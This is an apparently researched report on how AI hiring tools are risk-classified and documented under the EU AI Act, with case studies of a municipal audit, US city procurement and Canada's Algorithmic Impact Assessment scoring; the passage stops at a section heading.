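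The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The decision tree raised agreement from 0.32 to 0.44 on the easy cases but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.09 on the hard ones. The numbers of answers are small, but it makes sense that a tree would not help on hard cases, because putting questions in order doesn't settle what a term like "significant harm" means, and both lawyers and non-lawyers found that term difficult.

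Many of appliedAI's unclear cases from 2023 were unclear because the Act's terms were hard to apply. One system used cameras beside a railway to find damaged parts on passing freight trains. Missing damage could be dangerous, but the cameras and software were not part of the train, so it was unclear whether they counted as a "safety component". Another system suggested routes to truck drivers, and it was unclear whether it was allocating tasks to a worker, which is a high-risk use, or only giving advice that the driver may ignore.

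The final Act defines "safety component", but the term still confused employees in the company study. The definition differs from the one in the EU's Machinery Regulation, so an engineer who knows that law well could choose the wrong tier without noticing.

Experts can also disagree with a reasonable answer. In the test by Virgolin and colleagues, the question that assistants failed most often was whether a system that structures information or removes duplicates for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The experts wanted a clear "no". The assistants tended to reply "not necessarily", and the marking model failed 45 of the 48 answers. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

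The assistants' answer is arguably more accurate legally, because profiling or a linked module can still make such a system high-risk. An employer that took the flat "no" literally could wrongly treat a CV tool as exempt. The reliability of any accuracy figure for AI Act classification therefore depends on the quality of the answer key.

The two German surveys, the decision-tree test and the company study were all finished before the European Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026. The worked examples in the guidelines should settle some of the disputes, particularly about exemptions, but none of these studies could test whether they do.

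### Missing information

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which contains the results from 2023, acknowledges that a lack of information about some systems contributed to unclear classifications. It does not say how many of the 42 unclear systems this affected. The later survey is more specific and gives examples of what was missing:

| Product | What the public description left open | Who probably knows |
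|---|---|---|
| Platform that predicts problems in batteries | Whether it performs a safety function, for example in critical infrastructure | The buyer |
| Software that tracks people's movements in ordinary video | Whether it can also identify them | The vendor |
| AI agent that scans world news | Whether it writes new text or only selects articles | The vendor, or anyone who tries it |
| Shift-planning software | Whether it uses employees' characteristics or only expected customer numbers | The vendor, and the buyer if it chooses the settings |

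A better vendor document would have settled the question about identifying people but not the one about batteries, because the same platform might monitor delivery bikes for one customer and a power grid for another. In 2023 appliedAI advised buyers to ask the vendor which risk class applies and whether it stays the same in their own use. This is sensible, but the vendor's answer to the second question depends on how well the buyer describes that use.

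The most direct way to measure the effect of missing information would be to have one group classify systems from the vendors' documents alone, and another classify the same systems with full access, including the code, test results and the deployer's plans. Researchers could then count how often the two groups chose different tiers. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest study is *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a tool that reads a system's documentation, but not its code, and looks for 44 facts that matter under the Act. A language model proposes a value for each fact and must quote a passage for it, and a fixed set of rules then derives the risk tier. They ran the tool on two open-source systems, one that ranks CVs and one that segments medical images and predicts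 body statistics from the scans.

The tool left 38 of the 44 facts blank for the hiring system and 39 for the imaging system. It labelled both high-risk. Five AI ethics experts then gave their own readings, and all agreed about the hiring system. For the imaging system, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell. Two of them said the documentation alone did not support the rule about biometric categorisation that had decided the tier.

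The study's design probably makes documents look more useful than they are. The researchers chose systems whose files stated the facts that decide the tier, and they picked the imaging system because its deciding fact was open to dispute. The experts saw the tool's output before they answered, and they were not lawyers. Nobody checked the tiers against the code or a real deployment.

Still, the hiring system shows that a classifier can reach a firm answer with most of the facts missing. If a document says that a tool ranks applicants, the tool is high-risk unless something unusual applies, and the other 38 facts hardly matter. A "not high-risk" label for a hiring tool is much harder to support, because the classifier has to rule out profiling, hidden scoring and links to other systems, among other things. Vendors' documents rarely list what a product does not do, so a blank could mean that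 a feature is absent or that the vendor did not mention it.

A buyer can reduce this uncertainty by asking the vendor to state in writing what the system does not do. For a CV tool, the vendor could state that the tool does not score or rank applicants, infer personal traits, or order search results by estimated suitability. The buyer could test some of these statements, and a false one would be much harder to excuse than a vague word like "organises".

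## When the vendor itself depends on a model maker's documents

An employer can ask a vendor to state in writing that its CV tool does not infer applicants' personal traits. Some vendors cannot honestly do so, because their tool sends each CV to a language model that another company built and runs. Such a vendor, called a downstream provider, knows the model mainly from the model maker's documents and its own tests, so it has much the same problem with the model maker as the employer has with the vendor.

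*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes several chains of AI suppliers. In a fairly simple one, a vendor builds its product on a general assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT. The vendor has a contract with Microsoft but perhaps none with OpenAI, and it may not know every supplier further up. With AI agents, the chain can grow while the system is running. For example, an agent may call a web search service whose owner doesn't know that a hiring tool is using it.

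Information is lost at each step from model maker to vendor to employer. The model maker knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, but passes on only part of this. The vendor knows which version it uses and what instructions it gives the model, but the employer learns little of either. Only the employer knows its applicants and the languages they write in, and this information doesn't reach the vendor or the model maker. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a rejected applicant has the right to ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision, and the employer must then account for a score from a model whose maker it has never dealt with.

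### One file for authorities, a shorter one for vendors

The Act has separate rules for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires these makers to write two sets of documents. The AI Office and national authorities can request the longer set, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, a copy of the official list, gives its minimum contents. The shorter set goes to companies that plan to build the model into their own systems, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists its contents. An employer that only buys the finished tool has no right to either set.

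| Information about the model | Authorities, on request | Vendor building on the model | Employer buying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Only if the maker publishes it |
| Longest input the model accepts | Not listed | Yes | Only if the maker publishes it |
| Type and origin of training data | Yes | Yes | A public summary of the training content |
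| Number of data points, how the maker obtained them, methods for detecting bias | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Design choices and what the maker optimised the model for | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Computing power used in training | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Evaluation results | Yes | Not listed | The vendor's results for the whole tool, if it is high-risk |

A vendor that wants to know whether a hiring tool treats groups of applicants fairly would want to see how the model maker looked for bias. Annex XII does not require the maker to provide that information, but it sets only a minimum. Article 53(1)(b) also requires documents that give vendors "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties. A vendor could argue that this covers error rates on CVs in Polish. The maker could reply that the same clause protects its trade secrets,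 and the maker is the first to decide what counts as a trade secret.

If a maker releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it does not have to write either set of documents, but it must still publish the summary of training content. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable and widespread that their failures could harm society at large.

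### The documentation form and the written agreement

Model makers can use the Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from 2025, to show that they comply with Article 53. The code includes a Model Documentation Form with entries for the model's intended purpose, known limitations and integration requirements. A common form should make makers' answers easier to compare. But the form still largely separates what authorities receive from what vendors receive, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* concludes that it does not close the vendors' information gap. Makers that reject the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

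Vendors that need more can turn to Article 25(4), which requires the vendor of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with each third party that supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The original wording, which activeMind.legal reproduces, exempted suppliers of free and open-source tools but not makers of general-purpose models. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page keeps that exemption and adds "AI model" to the list of things a third party may supply. A maker of an open model therefore still needs an agreement under Article 25(4), even if it owes the vendor no documents under Article 53, although it is hard to see how it could sign one with everyone who downloads the model.

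Vendors of hiring tools cannot yet rely on this article, because it is one of the high-risk rules that start in December 2027. Vendors that claim an exemption from the high-risk tier never gain the right it grants. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* reports that it has not done so. Without such terms, a small vendor will probably have to accept whatever the model maker offers.

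In a longer chain, it is also unclear who should sign an agreement with whom. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires the vendor to have an agreement with each supplier, which is impossible if the vendor does not know who they all are. Schnurr recommends passing information from link to link. The vendor would sign with the maker of the assistant, which would get what it needs from the maker of the model. This is more practical, but Article 25(4) does not cover the agreement between the assistant's maker and the model's maker. The vendor could end up with only the information that the assistant's maker had negotiated for itself.

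### A recruitment system at a bank

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* applies these rules to one product. Clara Punzi and other researchers in Pisa worked with software developers and compliance staff at a bank, and six of the co-authors work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In their scenario, the bank is the vendor and its personnel department is the deployer. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers for comparison, scores each candidate, and produces a shortlist for recruiters. Several of these stages use another company's language model without further training.

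The team turned Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems, and Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions. A vendor must have evidence for every item. The vendor can answer some questions alone, such as which languages the system supports, but others depend on the model maker.

The team has not yet tried the checklist on a working system, so there is no count of the items the bank could not fill in. The team marked some kinds of evidence as available only with open models. A vendor that uses a closed model can reach it only through the maker's interface, so it cannot provide that evidence.

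Annex IV requires the vendor to describe what the system is designed to optimise for. The checklist covers how the system computes its score and whether the vendor can see the whole computation, including third-party components. With a closed model, the bank can test how accurate and fair the rankings are and attach the maker's model card. With an open model, it could also document the scoring algorithm. A recruiter who has only test results and a model card can tell a rejected applicant that the system usually ranks people well, but not why it gave her 61 out of 100.

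Annex IV also requires a description of the training data "where relevant". The checklist marks this item as not applicable because the bank does no training, and its other data quality questions cover only the test data. The bank's file on a hiring system could therefore be complete without describing the data used to train the system's most important component. The model maker's documents would give the type and origin of that data, but not how the maker checked it for bias.

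Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The bank can log each request it sends to the outside model and each answer it receives, but Schnurr notes that vendors typically have no access to the logs on the model maker's side. The checklist also includes a question about how the vendor prevents changes to the outside model from causing inconsistent results. After an update, the same CV could get a different score, and the bank might discover this only by resubmitting a fixed set of test CVs.

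Tests can make up for some of the missing documents. To answer the checklist's question about which candidate characteristics the vendor assumes will predict job performance, the team suggests ablation tests. These remove one CV detail at a time, much like the employer's test with invented CVs, and need no help from the model maker. Schnurr similarly observes that a vendor can test the accuracy of a finished system independently, and that a supplier's information mainly helps the vendor find the causes of poor results. But testers can only vary the details they think of, and a maker's list of known failures would help them decide where to look.

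### Does the gap change the tier?

Missing information about the model makes it harder to judge whether a system complies and is safe, but it seldom changes the tier. A vendor decides whether to ask the model for the dates of an applicant's past jobs or for a rating of the applicant, and that choice largely settles whether the tool is high-risk. The vendor knows what it asked for without seeing the maker's documents. If an employer asks whether a tool ranks applicants and the vendor replies that only the model maker could know, the employer should be suspicious.

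Profiling is harder to rule out. A vendor may tell the model to summarise each applicant's experience, and the model may add that one applicant seems unreliable. That arguably evaluates a personal characteristic, which would make the tool high-risk even though the vendor never asked for the comment. A vendor that claims an exemption has to explain why its system does no profiling, so it needs to read a good sample of the model's output. It should do this again after every model update, since its earlier explanation may no longer be true.

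The model maker's acceptable use policy can also affect the label. If the policy forbids customers to use the model to evaluate job applicants, a vendor that has built a ranking tool on that model has a second reason, besides the cost of compliance, to call the tool an "organiser". If the policy is public, an employer that knows which model the tool uses can compare the policy with what the salesperson demonstrated. The Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to identify the vendor. Punzi and her colleagues added the question of whether the instructions also identify the model maker.

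### What a buyer two steps away can find out

Employers usually have no contract with the model maker, so they depend on what it publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, using 100 indicators such as whether they reveal the wages of the people who label their data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten companies averaged 37 points in October 2023 and that 14 companies averaged 58 on the same indicators six months later. In the latest edition, published by Wan and colleagues in 2025, the average fell to 40.

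Scores differ between companies much more than the average has changed. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, according to *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, a post on a site for software developers. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. So two vendors with similar hiring tools may be able to tell a buyer very different amounts about the model inside.

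DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of their models but still score poorly. A vendor that builds on such a model can examine it directly and collect the extra evidence that the bank's checklist reserves for open models. It may still know little about the training data, which is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

The index probably understates what vendors know, since they may receive more information under Annex XII or a contract. It is a better guide to what a buyer can check for itself. If the maker scores badly, the vendor may be the employer's only source of information about the model, and the employer should test the system more thoroughly. A high score is of limited help, because even a very open maker is unlikely to have tested its model on this employer's vacancies.

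### Why model makers hold back

The most obvious reason makers limit what they share with vendors is to protect trade secrets, such as source code, weights and internal documents. Schnurr notes that they may also regard performance figures as sensitive because competitors could use them. Punzi and her colleagues accept that such limits can be proportionate, but point out that the limits leave vendors with less evidence of compliance. Non-disclosure agreements partly address concerns about secrecy. Makers already have to write the longer file for the authorities, so sharing more of it with vendors would take little extra work.

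Security is sometimes a better argument for secrecy, because attackers could exploit a list of weaknesses. Schnurr proposes three channels, depending on how sensitive the information is. Makers would publish general facts, share test results with vendors in confidence, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. A regulator could then check a maker's safeguards without revealing them to vendors. But Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for the last channel, because it requires suppliers to inform the vendor. Schnurr thinks a contract could provide for a trusted third party, but involving a regulator would need official guidance.

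Makers also say they cannot know what thousands of customers will do with a model. Answering each customer's questions about each use would be expensive, and broad or speculative requests could delay the important ones. Schnurr would therefore limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier that still markets its model for those uses would lose this protection.

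Because uses are hard to predict, a maker can justifiably say nothing about how its model handles nursing vacancies in Portugal. But it can describe the languages in which the model performs badly without knowing any customer, so the same reason doesn't justify leaving them out. An easy exclusion would also help the makers with the strongest bargaining position. They could all put the same sentence in their terms, and vendors of hiring tools would have to avoid their models or use them without support. Schnurr worries that heavy or uncertain duties would make suppliers withdraw from high-risk uses, including valuable ones in medicine. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and Microsoft sells AI services to downstream providers.

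### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for model makers. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

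The AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. Makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Authorities see the Annex XI file only if they ask for it, so these requests give a buyer some protection, even though the buyer will never read the answers.

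The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets vendors report a model maker that they believe has breached Articles 53 to 55, for example by withholding the Annex XII documents. Employers that only bought the tool cannot use this channel, and the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is open to everyone, excludes breaches of those articles. An employer would therefore have to persuade its vendor to complain about the company that the vendor's product depends on.

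The employer can more easily ask for what it needs before it signs. The contract can require the vendor to name the model and its version, pass on whatever the model maker allows it to share, and give notice before switching models. If the vendor refuses to name the model, the employer cannot look up the maker's policy, training summary or transparency score.

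## A municipality assesses a vendor's recruitment tool

Employers rarely publish what they learn when they check a hiring tool. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes one such check. As it prepared for the AI Act, an unnamed municipality that hires large numbers of people had an outside auditor examine an AI recruitment tool before connecting it to its hiring process. The three researchers, from Umeå University in Sweden, worked with the auditor. Organisations in several countries already used the tool, but no outsider had reviewed it against the Act.

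The vendor had already labelled the tool high-risk, as the Act requires for software that evaluates job applicants. The case is useful because the municipality still had a good deal to find out, even though the label was right and the vendor cooperated.

### What the assessors had

The vendor supplied extensive documentation and gave a live demonstration. The assessors interviewed two of its representatives, as well as two municipal employees who had encountered the tool as job applicants elsewhere. They then held ten interviews about the municipality's hiring with recruiters, HR and technical staff, and managers with vacancies to fill. They also read the municipality's internal guidelines.

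They used this material to draw diagrams of the tool and the hiring process, showing what information each step receives, what it produces and who carries it out. The method treats both a recruiter's judgement and a scoring model as steps that turn one piece of information into another. An assessor can follow an applicant's answer from the chat window to the final decision and ask at each step what could go wrong.

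The tool has two main parts. A chat program asks applicants questions chosen for the vacancy and stores the answers without evaluating them. A separate scoring module then marks each answer, using fixed rules for some questions and language models for others, and combines the marks into a total. Recruiters receive a ranked list of applicants. For a minority of applicants, outsourced human assessors mark the answers instead.

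### What outside analysis added

Recruiters could open an applicant's record and see every question, answer and score, but not whether a model or a person had given the scores. The two work from different information. The model scores one answer at a time, after the software has translated it, which removes some clues about the applicant's language background. A human assessor reads the whole interview, so one answer may influence how they score the next. The vendor's own tests had found no detectable gender or ethnic bias in its most used scoring models, but those results do not show whether the human assessors are biased.

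The vendor had partly disclosed the human scoring. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), a companion paper on the same case, notes that the system documentation described when an applicant goes to a human assessor. A careful reader could therefore have learned of the practice, but not which scores it affected.

Applicants knew even less. The vendor told them that AI would interview and evaluate them. It did not tell them that the chat program had no part in the scoring, or that a person might score them. The assessors learned this by talking to people who had been through the interview.

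The vendor stated that the tool only supports recruiters, who make the decisions. But recruiters could not edit a score or change the ranking. If they disagreed with the tool, they had to read the answers and keep their own ranking outside it, while accepting the list took no effort. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, especially in recruiters with hundreds of applicants.

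The "support only" claim had no effect on the risk tier, but it moved responsibility to the buyer. If recruiters make every decision, an unfair rejection is the municipality's fault, even when it rests on scores that nobody there could correct. Brännström and colleagues say the stated purpose both promotes human oversight and is "a deferral of responsibility", whether or not the vendor intended it. They suggest the vendor could instead accept responsibility for specific parts of the process, which would turn a vague duty of oversight into concrete requirements for accuracy and transparency.

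The vendor's risk file matched many of the assessors' findings, but it focused on the accuracy and fairness of the models and did not fully cover human scoring or automation bias. The vendor can't measure how much recruiters will defer to its ranking in an organisation that has not started using the tool, but it does know that its screen has no way to change a score.

Little of this required access to the tool's code. Anyone who tries to correct a score in a demonstration, for example, will find that the tool has no edit function. But the assessors report no tests of their own on the scores, so the municipality still depended on the vendor's bias figures.

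### Three ways to use the same tool

For jobs with many applicants, the municipality asked people to record a video interview, which recruiters assessed before matching the applicants to suitable vacancies. Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of adding the tool to this process:

| Option | What the tool does | What recruiters do | Main danger for applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | Screens out people who fail fixed requirements, but may keep borderline cases with strong scores | Assess everyone who remains by video, without the scores | A wrong rejection at the start |
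| Side by side | Filters and scores | Assess the videos and also see the tool's scores | The score sways the recruiter, and no rule fixes how much it should count |
| Replacement | Filters, scores and draws up the shortlist | Choose from the shortlist, with no video interviews | A low score ends the application |

Suppose 400 people apply, 300 of them meet the fixed requirements, and the tool would shortlist 40. If the tool only filters on the fixed requirements, recruiters assess all 300. If it replaces the video interviews, 260 people who met the requirements are rejected without anyone at the municipality looking at their answers. The risk tier and the vendor's instructions, bias tests and risk file are the same in both cases.

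The companion paper makes a similar comparison for senior posts, where recruiters and the hiring manager normally score each CV themselves and then meet to choose a shortlist. It lists questions that the people involved need to answer, such as whether a candidate meets the criteria. Recruiters could answer that question before the tool arrived. They could answer it only partly if the tool's scores replaced their own first scoring, and not at all for the candidates it rejected if the tool also chose the shortlist.

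Nobody formally recorded the reasons for choices made in the shortlist meetings, so a personnel manager could not reconstruct a past decision from the records. The tool would have improved this one thing, since the manager could have partly reconstructed a decision from its stored scores.

Brännström and colleagues conclude that classifying the use makes more sense than classifying the product, and they suggest that classification by both vendor and buyer would make buying and auditing easier. This would capture the differences in the table, which the Act's tier misses. But the buyer would make the second classification, and it has its own reasons to prefer a low tier.

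### Three months later

In interviews three months after the assessment, municipal staff said they had used the report widely in planning. They had added formal checkpoints and documentation routines to the hiring process, including records of decisions they had previously made informally. The vendor had to disclose which applicants its human assessors had scored. Staff found the work demanding but constructive, although the technical language sometimes put them off.

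The vendor's disclosure is the most concrete gain, because the municipality could not have got that information from any document. The other evidence of success is weaker because it comes from people who took part in the assessment, and nobody measured whether hiring decisions became fairer or more accurate. Brännström and colleagues do not report whether the municipality went on to use the tool.

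This is one anonymised case, and the main paper focuses more on how well the method worked than on what the assessors found. Confidentiality prevented the researchers from quoting documents or interviews. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm, which was paid for the assessment but not for the research. This conflict of interest matters less for the individual findings, such as whether a screen shows who gave a score, because they are matters of fact. Nobody assessed the same tool with an ordinary checklist, so it is hard to tell how much the diagrams added to a good demonstration and persistent questions.

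### What other public buyers ask for and get

Most public bodies have a harder time than this municipality did. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves. Some had begun asking vendors about training data, test conditions, performance and fairness, often using questions from the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet.

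Vendors often refused to answer, citing intellectual property. They withheld model weights, training data and accuracy figures for different demographic groups, and some would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data. A few were more open, and one told a city about the limits of its drones, which helped the city avoid using them in places where they were inaccurate.

Buyers did not always know how to judge vendors' answers. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for a measure of statistical fit but did not know what value would be good. Other buyers did not know what to ask, and one city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give false information.

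Some of the cities classify AI purchases as high or low risk themselves, and high-risk purchases get further review and monitoring. Staff can fill in some of the forms before choosing a product, using a statement of what the city wants the AI to do. Other forms require performance figures, which vendors may withhold. Sorting saves time. One reviewer described telling colleagues that they would have approval for a low-risk tool by the next day. But if staff mistakenly classify a tool as low risk, they skip the review that might have exposed the error.

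Many purchases never reach a reviewer. In some cities, employees can buy cheap tools on a government payment card or sign up for free ones without telling anyone. Cities also join contracts that another government has negotiated, usually without adding their own terms. Vendors add AI features to software that a city already uses, and one of those features could rank job applicants.

Vendors filling in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* are meant to list each function of a product separately and describe all configuration options and default settings. A conscientious vendor of the municipality's tool would have mentioned the human assessors in it. But the vendor could not have reported which of the three options the municipality would choose, or how much time the municipality's recruiters would have for each applicant.

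The completed FactSheets contain claims much like "support only". Kuehnert and colleagues quote a vendor that manages bias "by a mandatory human review process". Given the municipality's experience, a buyer should ask what the reviewer sees, whether she can change the result, and how many cases she handles in an hour. Another vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". That answer is unhelpful, but the buyer can respond by describing its plans. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the FactSheet as the start of a conversation and adding audits, pilots or tests. They advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certification on vendors' answers alone.

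### Whether small buyers have bargaining power

A buyer's authority to refuse a purchase seems to matter at least as much as its size. One official interviewed by Johnson and colleagues turned down a purchase because the vendor called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary", which the city's policy did not accept as a reason to withhold it. That city had between 200,000 and 500,000 residents, far from the largest in the study. In other cities, the staff who reviewed AI could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards.

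The timing of an assessment also matters, because cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall, and they often did not renegotiate afterwards. Some could not turn off new AI features in office software that they depended on, although one city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker. The municipality in the Umeå study examined its tool before integration, when rejecting it was still easy.

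The position in England looks similar. *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024) draws on interviews with 29 experts from 19 organisations, including AI suppliers, and a workshop with 17 participants. It found that local government buyers rely on the industry's expertise and struggle to assess suppliers' claims. A few large suppliers dominate the market, which limits choice and makes it hard to switch. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide for English councils, also concludes that staff need more support to question AI companies and to write contracts that let them track a product's effects. It relies partly on *Spending wisely*, so it is not fully independent evidence.

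Buyers can also act together. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page, the city's privacy staff found that vendors hesitated to share information about privacy and data use. They told other governments about the problem, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023. By August 2025, the GovAI Coalition had more than 850 member agencies, according to its slides. The coalition now expects vendors to submit a FactSheet if they want to join it or sell to its members.

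This gets vendors to fill in the form but, judging by their thin answers, not to reveal much. A small town might learn more from another government's assessment than from another completed form, and Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments share their experiences as buyers. The municipality's findings about hidden human scoring and scores that can't be edited would apply to every customer with the same version of the tool. A town that used those findings would still have to work out where the tool fits into its own hiring, and who reads the answers of the applicants the tool ranks last.

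## Canada: federal departments score their own systems

In Canada, the federal department that will use an AI system sets its risk tier, much as US federal agencies classify their own uses of AI. The department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four levels. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal institutions, requires this assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes management rules for the federal civil service, maintains both the directive and the questionnaire.

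The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. The government last amended it on 24 June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting the NIST framework to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

The directive covers systems that make, or help officials make, decisions affecting a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as those on benefits, visas or government jobs. According to the slides of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), this includes systems that only present relevant information to the person who decides. Under the AI Act, a tool that "organises" job applications might avoid the high-risk tier because it only does preparatory work. A Canadian department using the same tool for its own hiring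 would still have to assess it, so any dispute would be about its score.

### From 65 answers to a level

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data carry the most points (55), followed by the decision's impact on people (52), the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The points scored add up to the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages the risks and produce the mitigation score.

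The department deducts 15% from the raw score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. Otherwise, the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is level III (high), and 76% or more is level IV (very high).

Each level brings its own duties. In the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the main ones were these:

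| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation on the system | As level III |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | As level I | A person must make the final decision | As level III |
| Explanation | A general one, published | As level I | Also an individual one for anyone refused a benefit or service | As level III |
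| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Peer review starts at level II, where the department must consult at least one qualified expert, and the riskiest systems need at least two. The 2024 review proposed stricter requirements at the lower levels, with a notice at level I and an assistant deputy minister's approval at levels I and II. It also proposed that people be able to override any system's decisions.

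### How one point changes the level

Suppose a department buys a tool that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit, and the tool's raw impact score is 93 out of 169 (55%), which puts it at level III. If the department scores 61 of the 77 mitigation points (79%), the tool stays at level III. With one more point (80.5%), the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score, which leaves 79.05 points (46.8%) and moves the tool down to level II.

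Under the duties in the table, the tool could then refuse applicants without a person making the final decision, and the directive would no longer require the department to give each of them an individual explanation. The deputy head would not have to approve the tool either. The benefit is as important to applicants as before, and a wrong refusal is as hard to reverse.

The same thing happens to any raw score between 51% and almost 59%, and scores from 76% to about 88% drop from level IV to level III. Departments near a boundary therefore have a strong reason to look for one more mitigation question they can answer "yes".

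One argument for the discount is that it encourages departments to take precautions, some of which reduce harm. A working appeal process, for example, helps people whom the system wrongly refuses. But a "yes" often shows only that the department follows the rules, because the directive requires an appeal route, bias testing and monitoring at every level, and the questionnaire awards mitigation points for these.

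Departments complete the questionnaire twice, first at the start of the design phase and again before launch. In the first version, many of the mitigation questions begin with "Will you", so a department can answer by promising to act later. In the second, the questions cover what the department has already done, and the department must publish this version.

### Which answers come from the vendor

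The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the questions in full. A department can answer many of the most important ones without help because it knows whether a decision is reversible, how long the effects could last, and what happens to people the system overlooks. This knowledge is the main advantage of having the deployer set the tier. Two departments using the same product for different decisions can rightly arrive at different levels.

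Other answers depend on facts about the product. If the department bought it, the answers come from the vendor or from whatever the department can test:

| Question | Counts towards | What the department can check |
|---|---|---|
| Will the algorithm keep learning as people use it? | Raw score | Resubmit the same cases some months later |
| Do the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination? | Raw score | Only the results for its own clients |
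| Could some variables stand in for protected characteristics such as ethnicity? | Raw score | Only if the vendor lists the variables |
| Can the system give reasons for its decisions? | Mitigation score | Whether reasons appear, but not whether they are the real ones |
| Is there an up-to-date log of changes to the model? | Mitigation score | Whether a log exists, but hardly whether it is complete |
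| Did developers take steps against bias? | Mitigation score | Little, without the vendor's test reports |

Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. For risk questions, missing information can therefore lower the risk tier. Suppose the vendor of the disability tool gives no useful answers to questions that would have added 10 of the 93 points. The raw score falls to 83, or 49%, which puts the tool at level II before the department has claimed any mitigation.

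Milgrom's sceptical buyer assumes that anything the seller leaves out is unfavourable. By the same reasoning, a better rule would give unknown answers the highest score until the department finds out more. Some products would then score too high, but their vendors could fix that by supplying the missing information.

The questionnaire is stricter about some kinds of silence. It asks whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether it is hard to interpret, and a "yes" presumably adds to the raw score. So a vendor that openly refuses to explain its algorithm may raise the tool's score, while one that never replies may lower it. On training data, a department can answer "Unsure", but it must explain why.

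The instruction matters more than it used to. The sections on the system and the algorithm in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now carry 32 of 169 points, up from 6 of 126 in an earlier version. The new questions make the score more informative if vendors answer them honestly, but dishonest answers can also distort more of it.

The same instruction is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown answer earns no points. Roughly a dozen of the 41 questions concern features such as logs, version records and the ability to give reasons. If these questions carry average weight, they are worth about 22 points in total. A department can miss only 15 points and still get the discount, so the discount for a bought system usually depends on what the vendor says about its product.

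### Access, peer review and publication

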